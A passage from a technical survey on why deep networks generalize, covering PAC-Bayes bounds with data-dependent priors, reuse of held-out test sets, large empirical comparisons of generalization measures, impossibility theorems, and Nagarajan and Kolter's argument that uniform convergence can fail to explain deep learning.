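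These bounds depend on the posterior only through its average empirical risk and its divergence from the prior. If two models have the same empirical risk, favouring one more than the prior does increases the divergence without reducing the risk. The best posterior therefore reweights models by their empirical risk alone.

The prior's average risk can be a misleading guide to the guarantee. Suppose there are 500 examples and the prior gives equal weight to a model with no training mistakes and a model that is wrong half the time. The average risk is 25%, but the posterior can concentrate on the good model, and the guarantee is 6.2%. A prior with all its mass on one model with 10% error has a lower average risk but a weaker guarantee, 15.5%. A good guarantee needs some prior mass on models with low risk, and it matters little how bad the others are.

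To find out how much mass, Picard-Weibel and colleagues use a bound due to Olivier Catoni. For a number λ > 0 fixed in advance, it is

R(Q) ≤ R̂_S(Q) + λ[KL(Q ‖ P) + ln(1/δ)] + 1/(8λm).

Suppose that the prior gives mass p to models with no training mistakes, and that the posterior keeps only those. The KL divergence is then ln(1/p), and with the best λ the bound is √([ln(1/p) + ln(1/δ)]/2m). The bound certifies an error of G only if the two logarithms add up to at most 2mG², which is 27 nats for 60,000 examples and G = 1.5%. At δ = 0.035, ln(1/δ) is 3.4, so ln(1/p) can be at most 23.6 and p must be at least about 5×10⁻¹¹. Their theorem also allows for models that make some mistakes, and requires a mass of at least 5.3×10⁻¹² on models with less than 1.65% training error.

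A prior can easily fall short of even this tiny mass. A model that guesses every MNIST digit at random has a probability below 10⁻⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ of doing so well. Picard-Weibel and colleagues also consider a much better prior, whose models sort the images perfectly into 20 groups, each containing images of only one digit, and then label the groups at random. This prior puts a mass of only 1.9×10⁻²⁰ on models that do well enough, which is still too little.

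The exact threshold depends heavily on Catoni's bound, however, and they expect tighter bounds to require less prior mass. For models with no training mistakes, the KL bound would certify an error of 1.5% with a prior mass of only about 10⁻³⁹⁰. The prior with 20 groups would pass easily and certify an error of about 0.1%. Random guessing would still fail by tens of thousands of orders of magnitude, so a prior with no relation to the task still can't give a good guarantee.

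### Witnessing generalization

Picard-Weibel and colleagues conclude that PAC-Bayes bounds with data-dependent priors show that a network generalizes but give no insight into why. The bound is small when a network trained on S₁ already does well on S₂, but it doesn't explain why training on S₁ had that effect. Nagarajan objected to held-out bounds for much the same reason.

The theorem also gives reason to doubt that a PAC-Bayes bound explains the difference between a network trained on real labels and one trained on random labels, even though the bound can be small for the first and vacuous for the second. If the best guarantees differ, the prior must already have put more mass on low-risk models in the real-label case. With a data-dependent prior, it did so because ordinary training on S₁ had worked.

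Similarly, experimenters were surprised to find that the KL divergence did not grow with the number of parameters. Picard-Weibel and colleagues suggest that larger networks, once trained on S₁, already have a lower error on S₂, so moving the posterior away from the prior reduces the error less. This explains the small KL divergence but assumes that larger networks generalize better.

García-Pérez and colleagues diagnose the problem differently, arguing that the KL penalty grows with the number of parameters even though far fewer dimensions affect what a network does. Their argument need not conflict with the theorem, because the theorem is about the best posterior of any shape, while their experiments use a separate normal distribution for each parameter. They too think current PAC-Bayes theory is very unlikely to explain why deep learning works.

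Priors that favour compressible networks are a harder case for the critics, since these priors can give tight bounds without being trained on the data. Picard-Weibel and colleagues credit the idea of compression rather than PAC-Bayes. That seems partly a dispute about credit, because the PAC-Bayes bound still turns the idea into a numerical guarantee that could have been loose.

### When labels are scarce

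Defenders of PAC-Bayes reply that a held-out test wastes labels. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues call a learning method self-certified if it uses all the available data both to train a model and to certify it tightly. In the three steps above, every example trains the posterior, even though only S₂ enters the bound. A team that runs a held-out test can retrain on all the data afterwards, but its certificate covers only the earlier model.

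To see when this matters, they took four public datasets of between 3,751 and 11,183 examples and randomly deleted up to 98% of each. They then compared self-certified networks with ordinary networks tested on a held-out tenth of the data. The self-certified networks had a clear advantage when at least three quarters of the data was gone. At the largest deletions, which left 92 examples of Spambase and 75 of Bioresponse, the held-out bounds were between 70% and 80%, while the PAC-Bayes bounds stayed below 20% for Spambase and 50% for Bioresponse. They saw no such difference on the two larger datasets, which still had more than 200 examples.

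The small size of the held-out set explains some of this. Holding out a tenth of the 92 examples leaves nine for testing, and even if the predictor gets all nine right, we can certify only that its error is at most 31%. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues acknowledge that the result may depend on this choice, though they found similar results when they held out a fifth. They also tried several splits for the prior and kept the one with the best certificate, which strictly requires a small correction to δ.

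Foong, Bruinsma and colleagues (2021), in *How Tight Can PAC-Bayes be in the Small Data Regime?*, reached a less favourable result with 30 to 60 examples. Their artificial classification tasks were simple enough that they could tune the learning algorithm, the prior and the form of the bound to make the certificates as small as possible. PAC-Bayes bounds could compete with the KL form of the held-out bound, but the exact binomial form was tighter. They also proved that no bound obtained by the standard PAC-Bayes argument can be tighter on average than the KL bound with its confidence term cut to ln(1/δ). When the posterior equals the prior, that limit is the KL form of the held-out bound, so matching the exact binomial form would take a new kind of proof.

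The two experiments are compatible. With fewer than a hundred labels, PAC-Bayes can beat a held-out test that uses a tenth of them, but neither experiment shows it beating the best available held-out test. Only Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues used real data, so it seems open whether PAC-Bayes could do so on practical problems of this size.

Data can also be scarce because each example requires running a robot. In *Deep Actor-Critics with Tight Risk Certificates*, Tasdighi, Haussmann and colleagues (2025) used 100 trial runs of each trained controller to certify predictions of how well simulated walking robots would perform. They split the runs into as many as six parts and used the posterior from each part as the prior for the next. In one environment, this gave certificates about as tight as those from simpler PAC-Bayes bounds with twice the data. This is good evidence for the recursive method,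 but their main comparison includes only PAC-Bayes bounds. The controllers were frozen before the runs, so a plain held-out bound on average performance would not have taken any data from their training.

### When a held-out set wears out

Another drawback of held-out data is that teams reuse them, often changing the model after seeing the results. Allouah and Duchi (2026) point out in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* that the test set needs to grow only with log k for k models fixed in advance, but in the worst case it has to grow with √k if each model may depend on all the earlier scores.

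Developers might avoid overfitting a reused test set if they respond mainly to clear improvements on the best score so far, because those improvements reveal little about the test set. Allouah and Duchi prove that this protection can fail when a benchmark has many criteria, because many more models can then be the best at something. They attacked four language-model benchmarks with thousands of submissions each. They saw a submission's task scores only if no earlier submission had dominated it. In 95% of trials on average, their final entry ranked first on the reused data but not on fresh data. They leave open how often this happens in ordinary development.

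Ordinary tuning seems to do less damage. In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) trained 36,000 models and compared choosing the best of 30 configurations on the test set with choosing it on separate data. Choosing on the test set inflated the scores, but in 20 of 24 combinations of architecture and benchmark, the average inflation was smaller than the normal variation between runs. The ranking of architectures barely changed. This is reassuring about benchmarks, but a certificate still needs a correction for choosing on the test set. For 30 configurations fixed in advance, the correction is small, at ln 30, or 3.4 nats.

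AI agents that improve systems automatically can reuse a test set far more often. Sun, Zeng and colleagues (*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, 2026) had a language model propose changes to a classifier over 200 rounds and used the same evaluation set throughout. Under existing acceptance rules, up to 20.7% of the accepted changes were not real improvements. The proportion fell to zero when the agent was told only which changes had been accepted and the acceptance test accounted for every possible sequence of accept-or-reject decisions. The final classifiers produced this way were almost as good as the best from any other method.

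*What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) shows how to calculate the penalty for such reuse. An agent submits up to 50 models and is told only whether each one beat the best so far. By the seventh improvement, there are about 14 million possible sequences of answers. Given the training data, each sequence determines one model, so the bound for finite classes applies, with a penalty of ln(14 million), or 16.5 nats. With 5,000 validation examples, the margin grows from 2.4 percentage points at the first improvement to 4.7 at the seventh. The restriction had little effect on performance. But when Bertran and colleagues gave agents access to the validation data and told them to maximise the score by any means, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on fresh data at 38 of 102 checkpoints.

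This is the description-length argument applied to held-out data. The penalty depends on how much information about the test set reached the developer, which can be much less than the information needed to describe the model. The safety judge's full description took 63 nats, made up of 80 bits for its parameters and an 11-bit code for their length. A team can therefore keep using a held-out set if it limits and records the feedback. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) uses the same held-out set to select a prompt for a model that screens for attacks and to certify the model's rate of missed attacks with exact binomial bounds.

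PAC-Bayes bounds have an advantage here, since a team that has fixed the prior can compare as many posteriors as it likes. The advantage disappears if the team retrains the prior after seeing a disappointing certificate, because reusing S₂ then makes it less reliable, as it would any other held-out set.

### Choosing between them

When labelled data are plentiful, the critics are right that a held-out test is the best certificate. For a model with 1% error on 10,000 held-out examples, the margin at 95% confidence is only about a quarter of a percentage point. If 60,000 labels are available, training on the other 50,000 is unlikely to reduce accuracy much. The case for PAC-Bayes is strongest when there are a hundred labels or fewer and each one noticeably improves the model, or when a team must compare a great many models and can't control what it learns from the test set. Even then, the team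 should compute the exact binomial bound for a sensible split before concluding that PAC-Bayes is better.

The critics' argument about explanation is strongest against priors trained on the data, because those priors already contain the success that needs explaining. It is weaker against a prior fixed in advance on some principle, such as a preference for simple models. A tight bound then shows that models favoured by the principle fit the data well, which was not guaranteed.

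## What would an explanation of generalization have to show?

The objection to trained priors assumes a standard for explanations, and researchers have proposed several tests that could form one. Two were mentioned earlier, that an explanation should use no more information than the learner had and that the quantity it relies on should rise and fall with the true generalization gap. That quantity should also help cause the gap rather than merely accompany it, and the explanation should identify conditions under which generalization fails.

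A 2017 experiment by Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, which Nagarajan describes, shows why an explanation of generalization has to account for failures too. A network that classified CIFAR-10 images well could also reach zero training error when every training image had a random label, but it then did no better than chance on new images. The architecture and training algorithm were the same in both cases, so an explanation based only on them would wrongly predict that the network also does well on new images after training on random labels. A correct explanation has to include something about the data.

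### What the explainer may know

In his thesis, Nagarajan limits the information an explainer may use because he objects to held-out bounds. The learner succeeded using only the training data, so anyone explaining that success should need no other data. In practice, this means calculating a bound only from the training set and the trained network. The rule prevents anyone from presenting a disguised held-out test as an explanation.

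By the end of the same thesis, Nagarajan had come to doubt the rule because of a method for predicting test error with unlabelled images. He and his collaborators trained two networks on the same task and counted how often they disagreed on new images. In one experiment with 10,000 training images per network, the average test error was 33.6% and the networks disagreed on 34.8% of new images. When the networks differed only in their starting parameters, the match was looser, with 33.7% error and 30.7% disagreement. He proved that the two rates are equal on average if the networks are calibrated as a group, which roughly means that a label with 70% of their votes is correct 70% of the time. The method uses images that the learner never had, but the theorem still gives some insight into why it works.

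He sets out his doubts as a dialogue between an Optimist and a Pessimist. The Optimist points to linear regression on normally distributed data, where mathematicians can calculate the error almost exactly if they know how much the inputs vary in each direction. The learner doesn't know this. With 100 examples in 1,000 dimensions, the training inputs span at most 100 dimensions, so the learner can't tell from them how new inputs vary in the others. If new inputs happen to vary very little there, this ignorance does little harm. The learner then succeeds partly by luck, and nobody could explain its success without knowing how little the inputs vary in those directions.

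The Pessimist replies that the learner may have discovered the favourable property from the training data. Suppose the photographs of each fish species form a tight cluster. Someone who assumes these clusters has not explained how the learner recovered them from a finite sample.

The two agree to divide generalization into deliberate and fortuitous parts. Generalization is deliberate to the extent that the learner inferred something about the distribution from its sample, or that its training algorithm favoured suitable models, and the explainer has to account for all of this part. It is fortuitous to the extent that it depends on properties the learner could not have inferred, which the explainer may assume. Nagarajan leaves open how to tell which properties of real images the learner could have inferred.

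The revised rule seems better than the original, but it needs a safeguard against assuming too much. A reasonable safeguard is to allow only assumptions about the data that could turn out false and that people can check without measuring the model's error on new examples. The assumption that each species forms a tight cluster meets both conditions. It is also false when the labels are random, which is when generalization fails.

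### Seven requirements

Valle-Pérez and Louis (2020), in *Generalization bounds for deep learning*, give a longer list of what a good theory should achieve. They ask that the predicted error should:

1. increase with the difficulty of the data, for example from MNIST to CIFAR-10 or as more labels become corrupted;
2. fall at the right rate as the training set grows;
3. capture differences between architectures, and hardly depend on the number of parameters once a network is large;
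4. capture differences between optimizers (the algorithms that adjust the parameters during training) and their settings;
5. be close to the true error, and at least not vacuous;
6. be efficient to compute;
7. come with a proof whose assumptions hold where people apply it.

They expect priorities to depend on the purpose. Someone searching for a better architecture might not need a proof, while someone deciding whether to collect more data would care most about the effect of training set size. For an explanation, the first four requirements seem most important because they test whether the theory responds to the factors that affect generalization.

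Their own bound meets some of the requirements better than others. It is a PAC-Bayes bound whose prior is the distribution of functions that a network computes when its parameters are random. Let p be the probability that such a network labels the whole training set correctly. As before, keeping only the networks that do gives a KL divergence of ln(1/p), so the KL bound becomes

R(Q) ≤ 1 − exp(−[ln(1/p) + ln(ξ(m)/δ)]/m).

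(Valle-Pérez and Louis use a slightly different form.) With 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, even a probability p as small as 10⁻⁴³⁴ gives a bound of about 9.6%. Random networks are less likely to produce an irregular labelling, so corrupting the labels lowers p and raises the bound.

In more than 1,000 experiments with 19 architectures and five image datasets, the bound was non-vacuous and followed the effects of data difficulty, training set size and architecture. Valle-Pérez and Louis describe their results on computation and rigour as promising but inconclusive. The bound can't meet the fourth requirement, because p depends on the architecture and the data but not on the training method.

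### Ranking 2,187 networks

By 2019, researchers had proposed dozens of quantities that might account for generalization, but they had usually tested them on only a few networks. Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues made the first large comparison in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (2019). They varied seven settings, such as depth, width, learning rate and optimizer, with three options for each. This gave 3⁷ = 2,187 convolutional networks, which they trained on CIFAR-10 images. Repeated runs and a second dataset brought the total to more than 10,000. They trained the networks to nearly the same training loss, because differences in that loss would have helped to predict the generalization gap.

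For each network they calculated more than 40 measures, which are supposed to be larger when the gap is larger. Their basic score for a measure was Kendall's τ, an average over all pairs of networks. A pair counts as +1 if the network with the higher value also has the larger gap, and −1 if it has the smaller one. τ is 1 if the measure ranks every pair correctly and about 0 if it is unrelated to the gap.

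A measure can get a good τ just by tracking a single setting. For example, a measure that recorded only a network's depth, and guessed between networks of equal depth, would get a τ of 0.362. Jiang and colleagues therefore added a second score, Ψ, which compares only networks that differ in one setting and then averages the results over the seven settings. The depth measure gets a Ψ of 0.11.

Their third score was an attempt to detect causation. A higher learning rate might reduce both a measure and the gap even if the measure has no effect on the gap. To allow for this, they calculated how much knowing whether a measure rose or fell reveals about whether the gap rose or fell, given the values of up to two settings. The score was the lowest result, on a scale from 0 to 1.

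| Measure | τ | Ψ | Information given the settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | −0.18 | −0.15 | 0.000 |
| Spectral-norm bound | −0.54 | −0.43 | 0.036 |
| Distance from the starting parameters | −0.26 | −0.34 | 0.013 |
| Path norm | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.024 |
| PAC-Bayes bound, prior centred on zero | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.023 |
| Sharpness, relative to parameter size | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.054 |
| Gradient noise at the end of training | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.033 |
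| For comparison: true gap plus random noise | 0.71 | 0.49 | 0.164 |

The spectral norm of a layer is the most that the layer can stretch its input, and the bound multiplies these norms together. The path norm multiplies the squared weights along each route through the network and adds up the products. Sharpness is high if a small change to the parameters in the worst direction raises the training error to 10%. Gradient noise is the variation in the training updates from one batch of examples to the next. The noise in the last row has a standard deviation of two percentage points.

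Sharpness did best, with a slightly higher Ψ than even the noisy true gap. The spectral-norm bound did worst. For each of the seven settings, the bound tended to be larger when the gap was smaller. This doesn't contradict the theorem behind the bound, since an upper limit can rise while the quantity below it falls. The same bound does fairly well on the third score because that score ignores the direction of a relationship. Spectral norms evidently carry information about generalization, but the relationship is the opposite of the one the bound suggests.

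The causal evidence is weak even for sharpness. Its score of 0.054 is a third of the noisy gap's, and the test accounts for only two of the seven settings at a time. A more direct test would be to add a measure to the training objective and check whether lowering it improves generalization. Jiang and colleagues explain that the result could be misleading, because the extra term might make the network harder to train, or ordinary training might already keep the measure low, so that adding the term changes nothing. They also note that they tested only small networks on image classification.

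### Judging a measure by its worst case

Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020) objected to the averaging in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*. They argued that a theory should be judged by its weakest prediction within the conditions it is meant to cover, because an average can hide a condition under which the theory always fails.

They trained 10,000 networks, ten for each of 1,000 combinations of learning rate, depth, width, dataset and training set size. They then compared combinations that differed in a single setting, such as a depth of two blocks of layers against three. For each comparison, they recorded how often a measure wrongly predicted which network would have the larger gap, and they judged the measure by its worst comparison. They left out comparisons in which the difference between the gaps was too small to distinguish from noise, which removed all but 328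 of the 4,000 comparisons involving width.

None of the 24 measures passed. In about 1.6 million evaluations, each measure had at least one comparison in which it was wrong every time, whereas a coin toss would be wrong half the time. Most measures correctly predicted the effect of a larger training set, although some norm-based bounds grew with the sample. Every measure mispredicted the effects of depth and width in at least some cases. One PAC-Bayes measure of flatness (the opposite of sharpness) predicted the effect of going from three blocks to four well, but was completely wrong about going from four to five. Almost all of its failures with depth came from CIFAR-10, where the smaller networks overfitted badly.

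Rejecting a measure for a single failure in hundreds of comparisons is harsh. Several measures were right in most comparisons, and after rescaling, many also predicted the size of the generalization gap better than a constant guess did, even in the worst case. The worst-case test is more useful for finding where a measure stops working than for deciding whether it has any value.

Dziugaite and colleagues also warn against requiring every useful measure to be a cause. A support vector machine separates two classes with a flat boundary, placed as far as possible from the nearest training examples. One bound on its error is proportional to the size of its weight vector. If we multiply all the weights by ten after training, every prediction stays the same, but the bound becomes ten times larger. The size of the weights therefore doesn't cause the low error, but it reflects how the training rule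 responded to the data and can still predict the error well if nobody changes the weights after training.

The same example shows that the right explanation can depend on what we want to explain. If there are far more examples than dimensions, the small number of dimensions is enough to explain why the classifier generalizes. If the classifier continues to generalize equally well when the number of dimensions grows, we need an explanation based on the distance between the boundary and the data.

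### Small changes to training

Both studies scored whether a measure moved in the right direction. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, also looked at how far it moved. They call a measure fragile if a small change to training hardly affects a network's test error but greatly alters the measure's value or trend. Their main experiments used ResNet-50, a common 50-layer image network, and FashionMNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing.

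The path norm had done fairly well in 2019, with a positive score for all seven settings. Zhang and Louis trained ResNet-50 with stochastic gradient descent on increasingly large samples, and the path norm fell steadily from about 10⁵. When they switched to Adam, another common optimizer, at the same learning rate, the path norm was near 0.1 and no longer rose or fell consistently. With Adam at a learning rate ten times lower, it started above 10⁵ and fell by four orders of magnitude. Test error was nearly the same in all three versions.

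They found similar reversals over the course of training. After the network classified every training image correctly, the path norm slowly declined under stochastic gradient descent but kept rising under Adam. When they corrupted more and more labels, changing Adam's learning rate reversed the trend in the path norm, but test error rose either way.

The PAC-Bayes measure with a prior centred on zero was less sensitive to such changes. But it gave nearly the same values for MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10, even though the networks made far more mistakes on CIFAR-10. An explanation based on this measure would not show why some tasks are harder than others.

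One of their interventions tests whether the size of a network's parameters causes it to generalize. Many networks contain normalization layers, which cancel the effect of multiplying the preceding weights by a constant. For these networks, Zhang and Louis prove that two training procedures give exactly the same function at every step. The first has a fixed learning rate and a fixed weight decay (a steady shrinking of the parameters). The second has an exponentially growing learning rate and a weight decay that varies to match. The second procedure can make the parameters enormous, which increases any measure based on their raw size, but the test error is the same under both. So the raw size of the parameters is not what makes these networks generalize. The experiment by Göring and colleagues is a rare example of an intervention with a positive result, because disrupting the grouping of images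 inside a network destroyed its generalization.

Zhang and Louis also examined compression bounds for image classifiers. As the training set grew, the compressed network's training error rose towards its test error, while the KL divergence stayed almost constant. They conclude that the bound is tight mainly because the training error is already high, so we may learn more from it about the compression method than about why the original network generalizes. This doubt is reasonable, but the bound does correctly predict that the gap between training and test error narrows with more data, because the penalty divides a nearly constant KL divergence by a growing number of examples.

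Some researchers would reply that a measure should change with the optimizer, because different optimizers find different functions. Zhang and Louis agree that it should change when predictions change, and object only to large changes in the measure when the error and the predictions stay essentially the same. The rescaling experiment is stronger evidence than the comparison between optimizers, because changing the optimizer usually changes at least some predictions, and two optimizers might reach the same error for different reasons.

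Stability alone does not make a measure a good explanation. Zhang and Louis calculated how much each measure varies among networks with nearly equal test error, after subtracting the variation due to random seeds. Parameter counts scored about zero, the best possible, although they explain very little. The bound that Louis had proposed with Valle-Pérez in 2020 passed the tests with different datasets and corrupted labels, but it does not depend on the optimizer. Zhang and Louis concede that their way of calculating it also leaves out feature learning, in which a network develops its own representation of the data. They therefore use it as a benchmark and ask anyone who proposes a new measure to report how it responds to different optimizers, datasets and lengths of training.

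### Why some assumption about the task is necessary

Even a measure that nobody has found yet could not give a tight bound for every task if it depended only on the training set, the learned model and the class of models. *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* proves this for a class with VC dimension d and at most d/2 training examples. No number calculated from those three things can always be within about 12.5 percentage points of the population risk, and any such number fails to be that close for at least 49% of the combinations of algorithm and distribution that the theorem considers.

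A simplified version of the argument shows where the 12.5 points come from. There are 20,000 equally likely photographs, 10,000 training examples, and a class of models that can label the photographs in any way. The learned model h labels every training example correctly, but at least 10,000 photographs are not in the sample. If h is also right about those, its population risk is zero. If their true labels have nothing to do with h, it mislabels about half of them, and its population risk is at least about 25%. The training set and h are the same in both cases, so any number calculated from them is also the same, and it must be off by at least about 12.5 points in one of them.

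Besides tight bounds, the theorem rules out a bound that is always exactly 30 points too high, because we could subtract 30 and get an accurate estimate, which the theorem also forbids. It does not rule out a bound that is accurate for some tasks and loose for others. The paper argues that the theorem covers many bounds based on norms, sharpness and Rademacher complexity when applied to large networks, but acknowledges that others classify these bounds differently.

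Information about the training algorithm can help. If an algorithm ignores its data and always outputs the same model, the training error is an excellent estimate of the population risk. But the paper proves that an algorithm that learns well enough on certain tasks cannot have a bound that is tight for all distributions.

Parity functions illustrate the conflict. A parity function reports whether a string of bits has an odd number of ones in certain fixed positions. Any two different parity functions disagree on exactly half of all strings. When there are fewer examples than bits in a string, more than one parity function fits the sample. Suppose an algorithm favours some of these functions and so can learn them from few examples. It makes no mistakes if the true function is the favoured one, but it is wrong half the time if the true function is another that fits the same sample. A bound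 that depends only on the algorithm and the sample has the same value in both cases, so it must be off by at least 25 percentage points in one of them. This is relevant to neural networks because some architectures provably learn a suitable set of parity functions with stochastic gradient descent.

A bound can avoid this problem by assuming something about the distribution as well as the algorithm, such as that the algorithm favours the true function. *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* recommends developing bounds for specific combinations of the two. The need for an assumption about the distribution supports Nagarajan's Optimist, since nothing in the training data distinguishes the task on which the algorithm succeeds from the one on which it fails. However, the theorem covers a great many artificial tasks, and a bound could fail on all of them and still be tight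 for ordinary photographs. Whoever proposes such a bound would still have to specify which properties of photographs make it tight.

### Can experiments refute a theorem?

The blog post *Do we know why deep learning generalizes yet?* questions whether generalization bounds are the right kind of thing to explain anything. A bound is a theorem, so its truth depends on its proof and no experiment could refute it. It therefore doesn't make the falsifiable predictions we expect from a scientific theory. The post accepts that people can treat the rankings implied by bounds as predictions and test those, but regards this as forcing bounds into a role that doesn't suit them. It adds that most bounds do poorly on such tests.

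Dziugaite and colleagues, by contrast, regard any systematic rule for predicting generalization as a theory that experiments can test. Many bounds depend on the data or on the trained network, so whether they explain generalization in practice is an empirical question.

This reply seems right, as long as we distinguish the theorem from the explanation built on it. Suppose a theorem proves that the generalization gap is at most C, a number calculated from a network's weights. The theorem can hold even if C is large for real networks, or if networks with a smaller C have larger gaps. For example, one network might have a C of 30 points and a gap of five, and another a C of 60 points and a gap of three. Someone who claims that networks generalize because C is small is adding predictions to the theorem, and those predictions can fail. The results of Jiang and colleagues are strong evidence against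 the explanation based on the spectral-norm theorem, but they don't contradict the theorem itself.

The objection is more serious for vacuous bounds, because they are compatible with any error. By contrast, if a model certified to have at most 3.2% error had 10% error on a large fresh sample, either the original sample was very unlucky or an assumption such as i.i.d. sampling was false. An explanation based on a vacuous bound can be tested only on its additional claim that the gap moves with the bound. The proof gives that claim little support, so it needs experimental evidence.

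## Why may uniform convergence fail to explain deep networks?

Two results have cast doubt on whether uniform convergence can explain generalization in deep networks. It had seemed a natural basis for an explanation because it covers whatever model a training algorithm picks. The first result, from 2016, ruled out explanations that rest only on the size of the model class. The second, from 2019, showed that the obvious remedy, considering only the models that training produces, can also fail.

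### What random labels rule out

The random-label experiment mentioned earlier comes from *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016). One of their CIFAR-10 networks, with about 1.6 million parameters, reached 100% training accuracy on both true and random labels. Its test accuracy was 86% after training on the true labels and 10% after training on the random ones. On ImageNet, a much larger image collection with 1,000 classes, a similar network fitted 95% of a million random labels.

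This is a problem for any bound calculated only from the model class and the sample size, such as one based on the VC dimension. Such a bound has to hold for every distribution, including one with random labels, where the gap was 90 percentage points. It therefore can't be much lower than 90 points, even for the true labels, where the gap was only 14. Bounds based on Rademacher complexity fail more directly, because these networks fit random labels almost perfectly.

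Regularization, meaning techniques such as weight decay that discourage complicated models, does not explain the 86% accuracy, because the networks were trained without any. When Zhang and colleagues added weight decay and randomly cropped the training images, accuracy rose only to 89%. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains why the experiment also counts against the idea that the training algorithm can reach only a small, simple part of the class. If the algorithm could reach only simple models, its training error on the random labels would have been high.

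Uniform convergence could still explain why deep networks generalize if training produces complicated networks when the labels are random and simple ones when the labels follow a pattern. A bound could then use a property of the trained network that differs between the two cases.

### Norm and margin bounds

Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017) proposed such a property in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*. It combines the spectral norms of the layers with the margin, which is how far the network's score for the correct class exceeds its highest score for any other class. A network counts as simple if it separates the classes by a wide margin without stretching its inputs much.

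Their theorem holds for every network and every margin γ at once. With probability at least 1−δ, the error rate is at most the proportion of training examples with a margin of γ or less, plus a term of order

‖X‖ · C / (γm),

where some logarithms and a small confidence term are left out. ‖X‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared lengths of all the inputs, so it grows as √m. C is the product of the layers' spectral norms, times a factor for how far the weights are from a reference network chosen in advance. If C and γ stay fixed, the bound shrinks as 1/√m.

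On CIFAR-10, this measure did distinguish true labels from random ones, because networks trained on random labels had smaller margins relative to C and therefore larger bounds. *A PAC-Bayesian Approach to Spectrally-Normalized Margin Bounds for Neural Networks* (2017) proves a similar bound in a different way. It randomly perturbs the trained parameters by amounts small enough that the outputs change by less than the margin, applies a PAC-Bayes bound to the randomized network, and uses the result to bound the error of the original network.

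### Bounds that rise with more data

These bounds shrink with more data only if the norms don't grow. In *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) tested whether the norms grow, using MNIST and networks of depth 5 with 1,024 units per layer. They updated the parameters after each example and stopped when 99% of the training examples had a margin of at least 10, so that networks trained on different amounts of data would be comparable.

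The test error fell in proportion to m^(−0.43). But the product of the spectral norms grew in proportion to m, which more than cancelled the division by √m, and both of the bounds just described grew at least as fast as m^0.68. With ten times as much data, the test error would fall by about 63% while the bounds would become almost five times larger. Even a bound based on a crude parameter count shrinks as 1/√m.

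The result depends on how the network is trained. With batches of 32 examples, the bounds did fall as the sample size m grew, but only as m^(−0.23), compared with m^(−0.44) for the test error. At a fixed sample size, smaller batches slightly reduced the test error but increased the bounds by about two orders of magnitude. Nagarajan and Kolter suspect that small batches add noise to the parameters, which increases the norms without harming performance on new data.

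These measurements count against particular bounds, but someone might still find a better one. So they then asked whether any uniform convergence bound could explain generalization in a case like this.

### A classifier that memorizes noise

The main example is a linear classifier simple enough to work out by hand. Each input has a signal part and a noise part. The signal part is x₁ = 2y·u, where y is the label, +1 or −1, and u is a fixed vector with squared length 1/m. The noise part x₂ is independent of the label and has D coordinates, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 32/D.

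The classifier starts with all its weights at zero and takes one gradient step of size 1 on the training sample. This gives

w₁ = 2m·u and w₂ = Σᵢ yᵢx₂ᵢ.

The signal weights w₁ point in the right direction. The noise weights w₂ are the sum of the training examples' noise vectors, each with the sign of its example's label.

An example is classified correctly if its score, y(w₁·x₁ + w₂·x₂), is positive. The signal always contributes 2m·u · 2u = 4m‖u‖² = 4. On a training example, the noise contributes the squared length of its own noise, about 32, because that noise is part of w₂. The noise of the other examples adds a random term with mean 0 and a standard deviation of about 32√(m/D), which is about 1 with 1,000 training examples and a million noise dimensions.

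| Type of example | Signal | Noise | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training example | 4 | 32, give or take 1 | About 36, correct |
| New example | 4 | 0, give or take 1 | About 4, almost always correct |
| Training example with its noise flipped | 4 | −32, give or take 1 | About −28, wrong |

The classifier is wrong on a new example only if the noise contributes less than −4, which happens about four times in 100,000, so it generalizes extremely well. Now suppose we reverse the sign of all the noise in the training sample S but keep every signal and label. The classifier gets every example in this new sample, S′, wrong. Yet S′ is a typical sample. It has the same distribution as S, because the noise is symmetric around zero and unrelated to the labels.

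To see why this defeats uniform convergence, take the most favourable version of it, in which the class contains only models that the learner actually produces. Write h_S for the model it learns from S. At 95% confidence, the argument goes as follows:

1. The bound may fail on 5% of samples. Let G be the collection of all the others. The class then needs to contain only the models learned from samples in G.
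2. A random sample S falls outside G at most 5% of the time. S′ has the same distribution, so it also falls outside G at most 5% of the time. Both are therefore in G at least 90% of the time.
3. For practically every S, the model h_S has a population risk of about 0.004% but an empirical risk of 100% on S′.
4. So there is a sample S for which all of this is true at once. Because S is in G, h_S belongs to the class. Because S′ is in G, the bound has to hold for h_S on S′.

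A two-sided bound ε limits the difference between population and empirical risk in either direction, so

ε ≥ |R(h_S) − R̂_S′(h_S)| ≈ |0.00004 − 1| ≈ 0.99996.

Nagarajan and Kolter prove that, for any confidence level above 75%, the tightest possible uniform convergence bound is vacuous even though every model in the class is almost perfect. With enough noise dimensions, the bound gets as close to 100% as they like.

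For any one model, misleading samples are extremely rare. But S′ misleads about h_S, and S misleads about h_S′, so nearly every sample misleads about some model in the class. We can exclude only one set of samples for all the models, and excluding 5% of samples leaves most of the misleading ones. Giving each model its own limit doesn't help if the limit depends only on the model, because the limit for h_S still has to hold for S′.

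*On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) points out that this is consistent with the classical theorem that, for two-label problems, a class is learnable only if uniform convergence holds for it. Learnability requires success on every distribution, while the puzzle about deep networks concerns a particular algorithm on a particular distribution.

### Two spheres

The linear classifier is artificial, so Nagarajan and Kolter looked for the same behaviour in a neural network trained in the ordinary way. Their data lay on two concentric spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with one class on the sphere of radius 1 and the other on the sphere of radius 1.1. They trained a network with one hidden layer of 100,000 units on sets of about 4,000 to 65,000 points.

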